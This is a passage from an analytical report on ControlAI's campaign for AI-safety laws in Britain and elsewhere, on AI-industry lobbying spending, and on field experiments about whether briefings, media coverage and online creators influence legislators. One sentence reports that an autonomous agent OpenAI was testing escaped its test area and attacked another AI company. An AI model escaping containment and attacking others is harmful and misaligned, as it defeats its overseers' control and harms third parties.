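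MPs never voted on NC12. They rejected the three other proposals they voted on that day, the closest by 246 to 162, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill then passed its third reading without a division. The version sent to the Lords, dated 17 June in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, did not contain the clause.

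NC12 therefore had little or no influence, since the Bill's text was the same as it would have been without the amendment. ControlAI did get a minister to say on the record that an existing general power could apply to an AI model, and campaigners can hold the government to that. But that power lacks NC12's distinctive requirements, such as the compulsory equipment, the drills and the reports on superintelligence.

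### British bills on AI by December 2026

ControlAI next sought an outright ban. It wrote the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* "to prohibit the development, deployment, and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

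The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes the government as exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, one of the Fridays it sets aside for backbenchers' bills. Ten Minute Rule bills come last on those Fridays, and most never get a proper debate. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. With the government opposed, this one had no realistic route to becoming law by December 2026. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness, and the bill did fairly well at that.

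Others besides ControlAI were also pressing for an AI law. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The Lords had also debated Lord Holmes's AI regulation bill on 4 June. One speaker said that peers' briefings seemed to come from the tech sector on one side, with counterarguments mainly from the creative industries and religious leaders, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief.

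When a peer asked about AI legislation on 16 July, however, the government pointed to a forthcoming bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government does bring in a narrow security measure, it will be hard to tell how much ControlAI contributed, because the committee's report or an incident in July could also explain the decision. In that incident, an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test area and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

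### Whether the campaign was exceptionally cost-effective

The assessment by lgonza and a co-author concludes that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British politics. It also argues that more money for ControlAI's outreach is likely to be one of the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from AI. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI also commented on a draft. To their credit, the authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but no independent party has checked the main numbers.

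They compare ControlAI with eight British campaigns, which they chose for variety and describe as relatively successful. Leaving out failures makes the comparison harder for ControlAI, if anything. The bigger problem is that only a few of the eight asked individual members of parliament to put their names to a specific demand, as ControlAI did. Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters, and a Palestine campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a mass letter-writing campaign, ended with a climate law.

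Two of those are close enough for a rough calculation. Zero Hour, a small group, asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill. The People's Pledge asked MPs to support a referendum on EU membership. The table shows each campaign's signatures divided by the time its parliamentary staff spent, based on the assessment's figures.

| Campaign | Signatures | Of which MPs | Length | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff-year | MPs per staff-year |
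|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | about 46 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 | 12 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 192 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 | 17–29 |

ControlAI is about level with Zero Hour and slightly ahead of the People's Pledge on all signatures, but it comes last on MPs alone. MPs matter more than the other signatories, because the Commons decides whether a government survives and usually has the final say on bills. Members of the devolved legislatures can't vote at Westminster. The 16-month period may also be too short, since the assessment counts from December and García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024. Counting from September would cut ControlAI's figures by a fifth.

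ControlAI had disadvantages that these numbers don't reflect. Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters and a mostly voluntary team, and Parliament had declared a climate emergency before the campaign began. The People's Pledge had a wealthy donor as chair, a sympathetic press, and polls showing 61 percent support for a referendum. ControlAI was asking about a danger that most parliamentarians had never discussed. But its statement asked ministers to keep a promise they had already made, which made it easier for a Labour MP to support than the assessment's "very high" novelty score suggests. Overall, ControlAI recruited at a good rate for an unfamiliar issue, but whether it was exceptionally efficient depends on which signatures are counted.

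An MP's signature also does not by itself change policy. Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, almost 30 percent of the Commons, but the assessment credits it with no change in the law. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, and 11 co-sponsored the amendment. The September letter is better evidence that supporters will go further, because more than 70 MPs and peers signed it to call for a ban, a much stronger demand than the original statement. If most of them came from the 93 Westminster signatories, around three-quarters of that group were willing to support the stronger demand.

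Nobody knows how much the campaign changed the chance of a law, so its cost-effectiveness can't be calculated. The three parliamentary staff put in about four staff-years over the 16 months. If their work raised the chance of a binding British law by one percentage point, similar work would produce one law per 400 staff-years on average. If it raised the chance by a tenth of a point, one law would take 4,000 staff-years. The 125 signatures are consistent with either figure, so they don't show whether the campaign is a good use of a donor's money. The assessment also lacks cost data, because it compares staffing and speed of recruitment instead of budgets.

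### Ministers and backbenchers

Most of the signatories have no executive power. Ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time, and a British government with a majority rarely loses a vote. The 15 former ministers who signed the September letter may still influence their successors.

Ministers, who can decide policy, mostly met industry. In the government's published lists of ministerial meetings from the last quarter of 2024 through the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of the 530, or about five a week. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry combined had 28.

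Comparing 530 meetings with one overstates the gap in some ways. More than 50 organizations shared the 530 meetings, averaging about ten each. ControlAI was aiming at backbenchers and peers, who don't have to publish their meetings, and it also briefed the prime minister's office. A minister who meets a chipmaker about a new data centre may not discuss safety rules. The assessment also probably mixes two ways of counting, because it gives a ratio of 8.7 industry voices to every other voice at the science department, but 314 meetings against 28 would be about 11 to one.

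The count is too low in other ways, because it leaves out meetings with ministers' special advisers, informal contacts and most of the work of companies' own government-affairs teams. Even with generous corrections, the imbalance would be large. ControlAI's three staff had room to lobby in Parliament because companies concentrate on the executive, but they then had to rely on backbenchers to take their argument to the ministers whom the companies see every week. With NC12, for example, the result was a polite reply and no change to the Bill.

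### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method elsewhere with even fewer people. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, according to Andrea (2026), one of its leaders. With one staff member each in Canada and Germany, it increased the number of lawmakers briefed in those two countries from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. Getting meetings therefore does not seem to depend on anything specific to Westminster.

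The results are harder to judge. Andrea says that ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, at which two of its people testified. The ethics committee heard witnesses in January under a motion of 17 September 2025 to study AI and its regulation (Canadian House of Commons, 2026). On the assessment's dates, ControlAI's Canadian staffer had started work only about a month before that motion. The committee may well have invited some of its witnesses, or spent more time on superintelligence, because of ControlAI. ControlAI is less likely to have caused the study itself, at least for this committee. Canadian lawmakers have since called for an international prohibition on superintelligence, in a campaign that ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* sets out.

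In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. That is roughly one office in six, a lot for so few people. But members themselves attended in at most a fifth of those offices, whereas in Britain nine out of ten briefings were with the parliamentarian. Members of Congress have less time than British parliamentarians and enough staff to send someone else. Aides do much of the drafting, so they can still be good contacts for a group that wants to change a bill's wording, but they can't sign a statement on the member's behalf without asking.

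Sobel introduced a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent AI in September 2026 (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Its timing is a weak reason to credit ControlAI's briefings, because many other groups and events were pushing American lawmakers in the same direction.

### What AI companies spend in Washington

AI companies have much larger lobbying teams than these groups. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 federal lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That is more than one for every two members of Congress, and about 250 for each member of ControlAI's American staff.

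Spending on AI lobbying has risen quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with fourth-quarter income 38 percent higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's federal lobbying spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, more than the chipmaker Nvidia's $1.25 million, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million.

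The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, found that major AI companies' spending on lobbyists jumped again in the third quarter. Its October report, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), links the timing to criticism of the industry from both parties and the prospect of tighter regulation. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months, the most of any large technology company.

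These totals are a poor measure of spending against AI rules. A company's federal disclosure covers all its federal lobbying, so Meta's $5.9 million includes subjects unrelated to AI. The disclosure leaves out lobbying in the states, which have passed many of the AI laws that companies dislike. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department about export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). On some of those issues, a safety group may agree with a company that spends more in a quarter than the group does in a year.

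AI companies, their executives and investors also gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Meta would need more than seven years to spend that much on lobbying. If congressional offices make more time for modest donors, they probably make even more for much larger ones. But Kalla and Broockman's visitors were members of one political organization, so the result can't be extrapolated to a company that has helped pay for a campaign.

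## Whether a briefing changes a lawmaker's position

A small advocacy group gets perhaps half an hour of a lawmaker's time in a meeting. The theory of informational lobbying predicts that good information should move many lawmakers, because they decide on far more than they can study. In 1971, for example, the Texas House of Representatives unanimously passed a resolution commending Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for "unconventional techniques involving population control". The member who proposed it meant it as a prank. In *Legislating while Learning*, a dissertation on how state legislators learn about bills, Zelizer (2018) asks what else a legislature might approve because its members had not studied it.

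Congress also has less help with research than it used to. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committee staffs are roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and that Congress's in-house research and audit agencies have lost 45 percent of their expertise since the mid-1970s. Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year. So lawmakers have plenty of information but have trouble telling which of it to trust. A group's facts may be correct and still look suspect, because the group has a reason to pick the ones that favour its bill.

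The economists Crawford and Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a listener can learn from an expert who has a different goal. Suppose the best strictness for an incident-reporting rule is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and only the advocacy group knows the number. The committee chair wants to set the rule at that number, and the group wants it 0.1 higher. The chair can't simply trust the group's figure, because the group has a reason to inflate it. Under the usual assumption that each side's loss grows with the square of the rule's distance from where that side wants it, the group can credibly tell the chair only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the chair then sets the rule at 0.15 or 0.65. If the group wants the rule at least 0.25 higher, the chair learns nothing from the group.

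In the model, the chair can't check the claim and will never deal with the group again, and these assumptions are too strict for most lobbying. But the model leads to two testable predictions. A neutral source should persuade lawmakers better than an advocate, and an advocate should do best with lawmakers whose aims are close to its own.

### Four experiments with lobbyists

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures. Three lobbyists with good contacts let the researchers choose at random which legislators received their information.

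The first experiment took place in March 2016 in the lower house of a southern state, where legislators have few staff and meet for about four months a year. It covered 16 bills to benefit veterans, each with a drawback such as lost tax revenue or opposition from business. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who still attended meetings of the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues. In pay, conviction and contacts, this advocate resembled the staff of a small AI group more than a corporate lobbyist would.

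The researchers randomly assigned some legislators to the advocate, some to a caucus staff member, and the rest to neither. Both used the same research and discussed four randomly chosen bills in person with each legislator they met. The advocate met 22 of 24 assigned legislators, and the staff member met 25 of 29. The researchers then counted cosponsorships, in which a legislator formally adds their name to a colleague's bill.

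Legislators cosponsored 16.3 percent of the bills on which nobody had briefed them, 13.5 percent of those the advocate covered, and 26.7 percent of those the staff member covered. The last figure is high partly because the staff member had, by chance, covered two popular bills unusually often. When Camp and colleagues adjusted for how popular each bill was, the staff member's effect fell from more than 10 percentage points to 4, with a standard error of 3.1, so it could easily be luck. The gap between the staff member and the advocate was about 5 points, with a standard error between 3 and 4. This is weak evidence that neutral staff persuade better than advocates, though Camp and colleagues state the contrast more firmly.

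The other three experiments took place in a northern state with well-paid, year-round legislators. In 2016, a private college's lobbyist emailed roughly 200 members of both chambers about two state budget items, student aid and capital grants for colleges. The lobbyist did the same in 2017 and also sent paper copies. In 2018, the president of a trade association for colleges emailed legislators about student aid. Budget items have no cosponsors and no separate votes, so the researchers counted tweets of support.

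| Experiment | Act counted | Support without the information | Support with it | Adjusted effect (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans bills, 2016 | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to +2.9 |
| College budget items, 2016 | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to +1.3 |
| College budget items, 2017 | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to +2.4 |
| Student aid, 2018 | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0 | up to about +3 |

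None of the lobbyists produced a detectable gain. Sending a report on the same item in both years didn't help either. Of the legislators who received the college's report both times, 1 of 85 (1.2 percent) tweeted their support, compared with 2 of 85 (2.4 percent) of those who never received it.

### What the null results can and cannot exclude

These results make large effects unlikely. The veterans' advocate probably didn't raise cosponsorship by more than about 3 percentage points, and the college's lobbyist probably didn't raise tweeting by more than 1 to 2.5 points. Smaller effects are still possible. Only about 3 percent of legislators tweeted, so a gain of 2 points would be a large relative increase.

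The 2016 and 2017 college experiments also tested only the effect of adding a one-page research report to an email asking legislators for a tweet. The results suggest that the report added nothing to the request. Every legislator received the email, including those in the comparison group, so the experiments couldn't measure whether the request itself had any effect. In 2018 the comparison group received no email, but dozens of colleges were lobbying on the same issue at an "Advocacy Day", so many of those legislators had probably heard the argument anyway.

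The researchers also had to leave out the legislators who mattered most. They excluded party leaders because the college's lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of the random assignment. The 2018 study left out holders of key committee posts as well. Lobbying might influence these people even if it has no effect on the average backbencher.

All four experiments tested lobbying late in the process, when the content of the bills was largely settled. A group that wants to influence what "serious" means in an incident-reporting bill would need to act earlier. A measure based on tweets could also miss useful responses. One legislator wrote back to the lobbyist to say they were on board and were talking to the chair of the higher education committee, which might have helped the college more than a tweet. The average could hide opposite reactions too, if the same facts attracted some legislators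 and put off others.

Camp and colleagues accept that each of these explanations may fit some of the experiments, but they doubt that any fits all four. The explanations fit the veterans experiment least well, because the advocate met legislators face to face, the researchers counted cosponsorships, and nobody else was lobbying on the bills. Camp and colleagues also suggest a more general reason to expect small effects, which statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, voters, journalists and lobbyists can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same decision, so legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time.

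### A briefing from inside the legislature

The year before the veterans experiment, Zelizer ran a similar one in the same legislature, also on 16 veterans bills. It is a chapter of the dissertation and was later published as an article, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018). A staff member from the Veterans Caucus offered 76 legislators a one-to-one briefing on four bills each, chosen at random. All 76 accepted, and 74 briefings took place in person within three weeks. Each legislator received a one-page summary of the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. The staff member told them that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

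Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills on which they had received no briefing and 13.5 percent of those on which they had. The gain was 5.0 to 5.4 percentage points depending on the method, clearly more than chance would produce. This amounted to about 16 extra cosponsorships from 76 briefings, or one for every five briefings. With the same percentage-point gain, a group that briefed 40 legislators on a single bill would add about two cosponsors.

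Two results in Zelizer's study fit the theory closely. The first is that briefings had more effect on legislators who agreed more often with the bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by how often a legislator had cosponsored the sponsor's bills on other subjects. When the two rarely agreed, the briefing did almost nothing. At the average level of agreement, it raised cosponsorship from 5.1 to 10.7 percent, and the effect was larger at higher levels. So the briefings widened the gap between likely supporters and everyone else.

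The second concerns a bill with a serious drafting error. Legislators who had learned about the error in a briefing were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and, even after the sponsor corrected the error, 17 points less likely to vote for it. This is weak evidence because it comes from one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the fact. But it suggests that the briefings did more than remind legislators that a bill existed, since a reminder would have raised support. The briefings also worked about as well on bills that reached a floor vote, which every legislator would have known about, as on bills that didn't.

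Briefings also affected legislators who didn't receive one. Some members of this legislature share an office. Combining this experiment with a repeat from the following year, Zelizer found that sharing an office with a briefed colleague was nearly 80 percent as effective as being briefed. This happened only on bills that reached the floor, perhaps because legislators seek a colleague's opinion only when they have to vote. Advocacy groups that count only the people they have met may therefore underestimate their effect, as may experimenters who treat officemates as unaffected.

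Zelizer was also the staff member. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes working for the caucus and personally meeting with about 75 legislators. Camp and colleagues write that the same staff member took part in the 2016 experiment, so one of the briefers in that study was apparently also one of its authors. This doesn't undermine the random assignment, but the comparison shows only that one well-prepared researcher did better than one passionate veteran, and the two may have differed in much more than their neutrality.

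### Over a meal or by telephone

*Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) found in California that lobbyists sometimes influence legislators. A lobbying firm randomly divided the state's legislators into three groups. It asked the first group for a meeting in their Capitol offices, asked the second for a meeting in a restaurant, and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support an education item in the state budget and to post that support on social media.

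Meetings in the restaurant had a clear effect compared with no contact, but meetings in the office did not. Camp and colleagues cite the study for a gain of 12 points, while its own authors give more than 25 in Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. The larger figure might cover only legislators who came to a meeting and the smaller one everyone the firm invited, but that would mean only about half accepted, and the authors describe the acceptance rate as quite high. Either way, each group had only about 40 legislators, so the effect amounts to roughly five or ten extra posts. One author is a partner in a lobbying firm, which is a reason to want a replication.

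The paper's suggested explanation is that people are in a better mood and have fewer interruptions over a meal, and that giving up time outside the office signals that a request is important. As in Zelizer's study, the approach worked worst on legislators who were ideologically distant from the group. Advocates don't need an expensive restaurant to try this, since lobbyists also reported using coffee shops. But gift rules limit what a lobbyist can pay for, and legislators may not accept an invitation from a three-person charity.

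A telephone call seems to do less. Camp and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Yan (2020), in which calls from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its legislation. Calls from constituents in the same experiment may have increased support. That fits Bergan's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), in which legislators who got such a call were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill.

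### When policymakers want the evidence

Most of these lobbyists were offering information that legislators had not asked for, and legislators' interest in such information varies a lot. In a field experiment described in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators don't care to learn what their constituents think.

Brazilian mayors were much more interested in research, according to *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave 764 municipal officials lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and let them trade some for the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36, and more for studies with large samples. Those who saw a result generally moved their own estimate towards it, though about a quarter didn't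 change theirs at all.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changes policy. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that trains mayors and represents them in the capital. They randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at its 2016 convention to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Experiments elsewhere had shown that such letters bring in more tax. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points.

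This experiment is the best evidence in this literature that a single briefing can change a policy and not just a statement about one. It produced one new policy for every ten mayors who attended, or about one for every 26 invitations. But conditions were nearly ideal. The letters cost little, a mayor can adopt them without winning a vote, and nobody lobbies against them. An AI incident-reporting rule, by contrast, needs a majority, costs companies money and has organized opponents. The mayors also trusted the organization that invited them, and the researchers were from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that local think tanks might get a different reception, and that the session may only have made mayors aware of the letters.

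In Congress, an aide usually hears the request. In *More than Mere Access* (2023), Furnas, LaPira and colleagues presented 436 staffers with an imaginary request, varying who was asking, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. The staffers were no more willing to meet donors or lobbyists than constituents. They were more likely to use the information, and to recommend acting on it, when it came from a think tank that shared their politics. The result for donors contradicts Kalla and Broockman's experiment with real offices. Staffers may not admit to favouring donors in a survey, or may not realize that they do. The think tank finding is less affected by this problem, because staffers have less reason to hide that they rely on think tanks they agree with.

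### The experiment on AI

Only one of these field experiments was about AI. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 U.S. state legislators. They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Two versions contained a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Two gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and two only described the think tank. In each pair, one version emphasized technological competition and the other ethics. Every email included an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

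The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended the webinar. According to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, compared with the basic email. The difference between the two was too small to matter. Ethical and economic arguments did equally well with legislators of both parties.

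The experiment measured engagement, not votes or opinions. The percentages are also relative. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the basic email, about 14 more would have responded to expert information and about 17 more to stories. An aide who clicks on a link may do nothing more. But a group seeking its first meeting mostly needs someone to open its email, and the experiment shows that a concrete case or a good fact sheet helps with that.

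Lawmakers' offices can open an email about an issue without engaging any further. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a university researcher emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment. Some received estimates of what it cost their own state, some received only local figures on how common it was, and others received national figures. Offices opened 22.8 percent of the first emails with cost estimates, against 14.8 percent of those with local figures alone and 18.5 percent of those with national figures. But the cost estimates didn't make legislators any more likely to click through to the policy brief or ask for a consultation. The higher rate of opening appeared only among Democrats, and even that result is uncertain, because the researchers assigned whole states to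 each version and the differences disappeared in models that took this into account.

Stories may also work outside AI. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports a similar pattern in a separate test of emails about substance use sent to federal and state lawmakers. Elizabeth Long, who led the study, advises researchers to keep emails "simple, authentic and personal".

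Schiff and Schiff found two other differences that a small group could use. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, so emails work worst where legislators probably know the least. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also engaged more. Both findings date from 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had a position on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2025), which describes an early period when AI policy looked bipartisan and legislators deferred to neutral experts, before partisan disputes became established. A state legislator in 2026 has probably received many more emails about AI than one in 2021 had, and is more likely to have chosen a side.

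### Why the results differ

The most consistent finding is that advocacy works best on people who already lean toward the advocate's position. This was true of Zelizer's briefings, the California restaurant meetings and the hypothetical requests to congressional staff. None of the experiments shows an advocate winning over an opponent. If this is general, a briefing is mainly a way to get sympathetic lawmakers to act, which would explain why lobbyists tend to visit lawmakers who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff see lobbying as help for allies and call it a legislative subsidy.

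Who delivers the information may also matter, but the evidence for that is thinner. Briefings worked when the caucus or the mayors' confederation gave them, while lobbyists' one-page reports and telephone calls didn't. But the California lobbyist did get results over a meal, so being an advocate isn't always a handicap. Meeting in person doesn't always work either, since the veterans' advocate did that and had no measurable effect. Showing support may also work better than offering facts. Stevens and Willems (2024), in *Information, politicization and reputation*, studied 158 interest groups on 65 European Union issues and found that groups had more influence on the European Commission's agenda when they emphasized how much support they had than when they emphasized expertise. The researchers didn't randomly assign what each group emphasized, so groups with broad support may have had other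 advantages as well.

Lawmakers would probably also resist politically risky requests more than safe ones, but the experiments barely test this because nearly all of them asked for something that would not get a legislator into trouble with their party. Even so, the college's lobbyist could not get a tweet. Lawmakers also have to care enough about a safe request to act on it.

Nearly half of the lawmakers at ControlAI's British briefings signed its statement, while Zelizer found one cosponsor for every 20 bills discussed. These rates aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI met only people who were willing to discuss the subject, and because signing a statement is different from cosponsoring a bill. Almost nobody signs a statement they haven't been shown, so ControlAI surely caused most of the signatures, but it may not have changed what the signatories believed. The two college experiments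 that sent everyone the same request could separate the effect of information from the effect of being asked, and they found that information had no effect.

A small advocacy group could learn more about the effect of its own briefings at little cost. ControlAI could not meet everyone at once, so it could have chosen at random which half of the lawmakers to invite first, then compared what the two halves said and did in Parliament before inviting the rest. The main problem is that, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 8 to 13 percent on a single bill, it would need nearly 600 lawmakers in each half, almost as many as in the whole House of Commons. Zelizer got around this by studying 16 bills at once. A group with one bill could detect only a much larger effect, but it would easily see one if its briefings persuaded a third of the people it met.

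If neutral sources persuade better, a group might ask a caucus or a legislature's research staff to brief members on its bill, but it would then lose control over what lawmakers hear. When a neutral briefer told legislators in the southern state about a drafting error in a bill, support for the bill fell. A group using neutral briefers would need to get its definition of "serious" right before the briefings start.

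## Reaching lawmakers through experts, journalists and insiders

A small advocacy group can work through messengers whom lawmakers already trust, such as a caucus that briefs its own members, a scientist, a reporter, a podcast host or an aide in the committee chair's office.

Reaching a lawmaker through someone else adds a step, which lowers the odds of success. Suppose a group has a one-in-four chance of getting a columnist to support its incident-reporting rule, and the column has a one-in-25 chance of winning over the chair. The chance of both is one in 100, so a decent meeting with the chair would be more likely to work. But if 50 legislators read the column and each is as open to it as the chair, the group can expect to win over one legislator for every two columnists it approaches. The indirect route makes most sense when the messenger reaches many decision-makers, or reaches one who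 would never agree to meet the group.

### Journalists and small outlets

For a group to reach lawmakers through the press, it has to interest a reporter, the story has to find readers, and someone in office has to care how those readers react. The best evidence is about the readers. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small American outlets and used 33 of them in their main experiments. They ran the experiment 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Each time, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks they expected to be similar, randomly chose which one the stories would run in, and counted Twitter posts on the policy area.

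The stories produced about 13,166 extra posts over the week, equal to 62.7 percent of an ordinary day's posts, or roughly 10 percent more than usual for the week. On the first day, about 3,300 more people than usual joined the discussion, but the effect had disappeared by the sixth day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did people with more and less influence on Twitter. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction of the articles, although this could be because different people spoke up, not because anyone changed their mind.

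Three small outlets can therefore get thousands of people talking about an issue. But King and colleagues measured public discussion, not policy, so the experiment can't show whether any official noticed. A burst of posts that fades within a week would probably help most just before a decision, such as a committee vote. The researchers spent almost five years winning the outlets' cooperation. The journalists also chose subjects they wanted to cover, so a group whose story doesn't interest reporters would likely have a smaller effect.

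Readers may also learn from a story without changing what they want from government. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with about 15,000 participants, run with Focus Online, a large German news site. The experiments compared the effects of true and false news about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. The articles had a large effect on readers' factual knowledge and approximately none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. Sponsored articles, which almost anyone can pay to place, affected knowledge nearly as much as the news pages did. So coverage of an AI failure may teach readers that it happened without making them want a reporting rule. It could still help a legislator who already wants the rule and needs an example.

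Small outlets also struggle to attract readers. According to *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion*, coverage from unfamiliar outlets changes opinions about as much as mainstream coverage once people see it, but people tend to avoid those outlets. A group can partly get around this by sending the article directly to the few aides who work on its bill.

### Podcasters and online creators

Popular commentators reach people who avoid the news. To influence lawmakers through them, a group has to interest a commentator in its issue, the commentator has to make a video or record an interview about it, and the audience has to be persuaded and then do something that lawmakers notice. Occasionally a lawmaker or an aide is in the audience and can be persuaded directly.

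*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest field experiment on this, run during the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December. Some participants got creators who mostly cover politics, others got creators who mostly make videos about subjects like food or comedy and occasionally bring in policy, and a comparison group got creators who almost never mention politics. The main results come from people who could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos, and who typically watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

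Followers of both kinds of progressive creator ended up with policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of followers of the non-political creators. A shift of that size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Part of the gap arose because the comparison group became more conservative, probably from spending more time on social media when right-leaning content was doing well. Followers of the progressive creators also directed more of their donations to liberal causes, but they were no more likely to register, vote or attend a protest.

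Chmel and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, since people who choose a creator probably trust that creator more than people paid to watch do. The estimates could also be too high, because few viewers will watch as closely as someone who faces a quiz every two weeks. *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026), a month-long experiment with college students, found no change in attitudes, so brief exposure may do little.

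The creators who rarely discussed politics changed opinions about as much as the political ones did, despite making far fewer political videos, and their followers rated them more trustworthy. This suggests a group with time to brief one creator should consider a popular science or comedy channel before a partisan one. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how many political videos each creator made.

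Neither experiment dealt with AI or measured what lawmakers did. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes a public audience in the hundreds of thousands, but audience size is a weak measure if viewers agree and then do nothing. ControlAI's British subscribers did email their parliamentarians, but few signatures followed.

### Open letters

An open letter lets a small group use the reputations of many experts at once. The group writes a text that famous people will sign, and journalists report who signed it. Officials then have to decide whether to respond, but they also decide how, which limits the group's influence.

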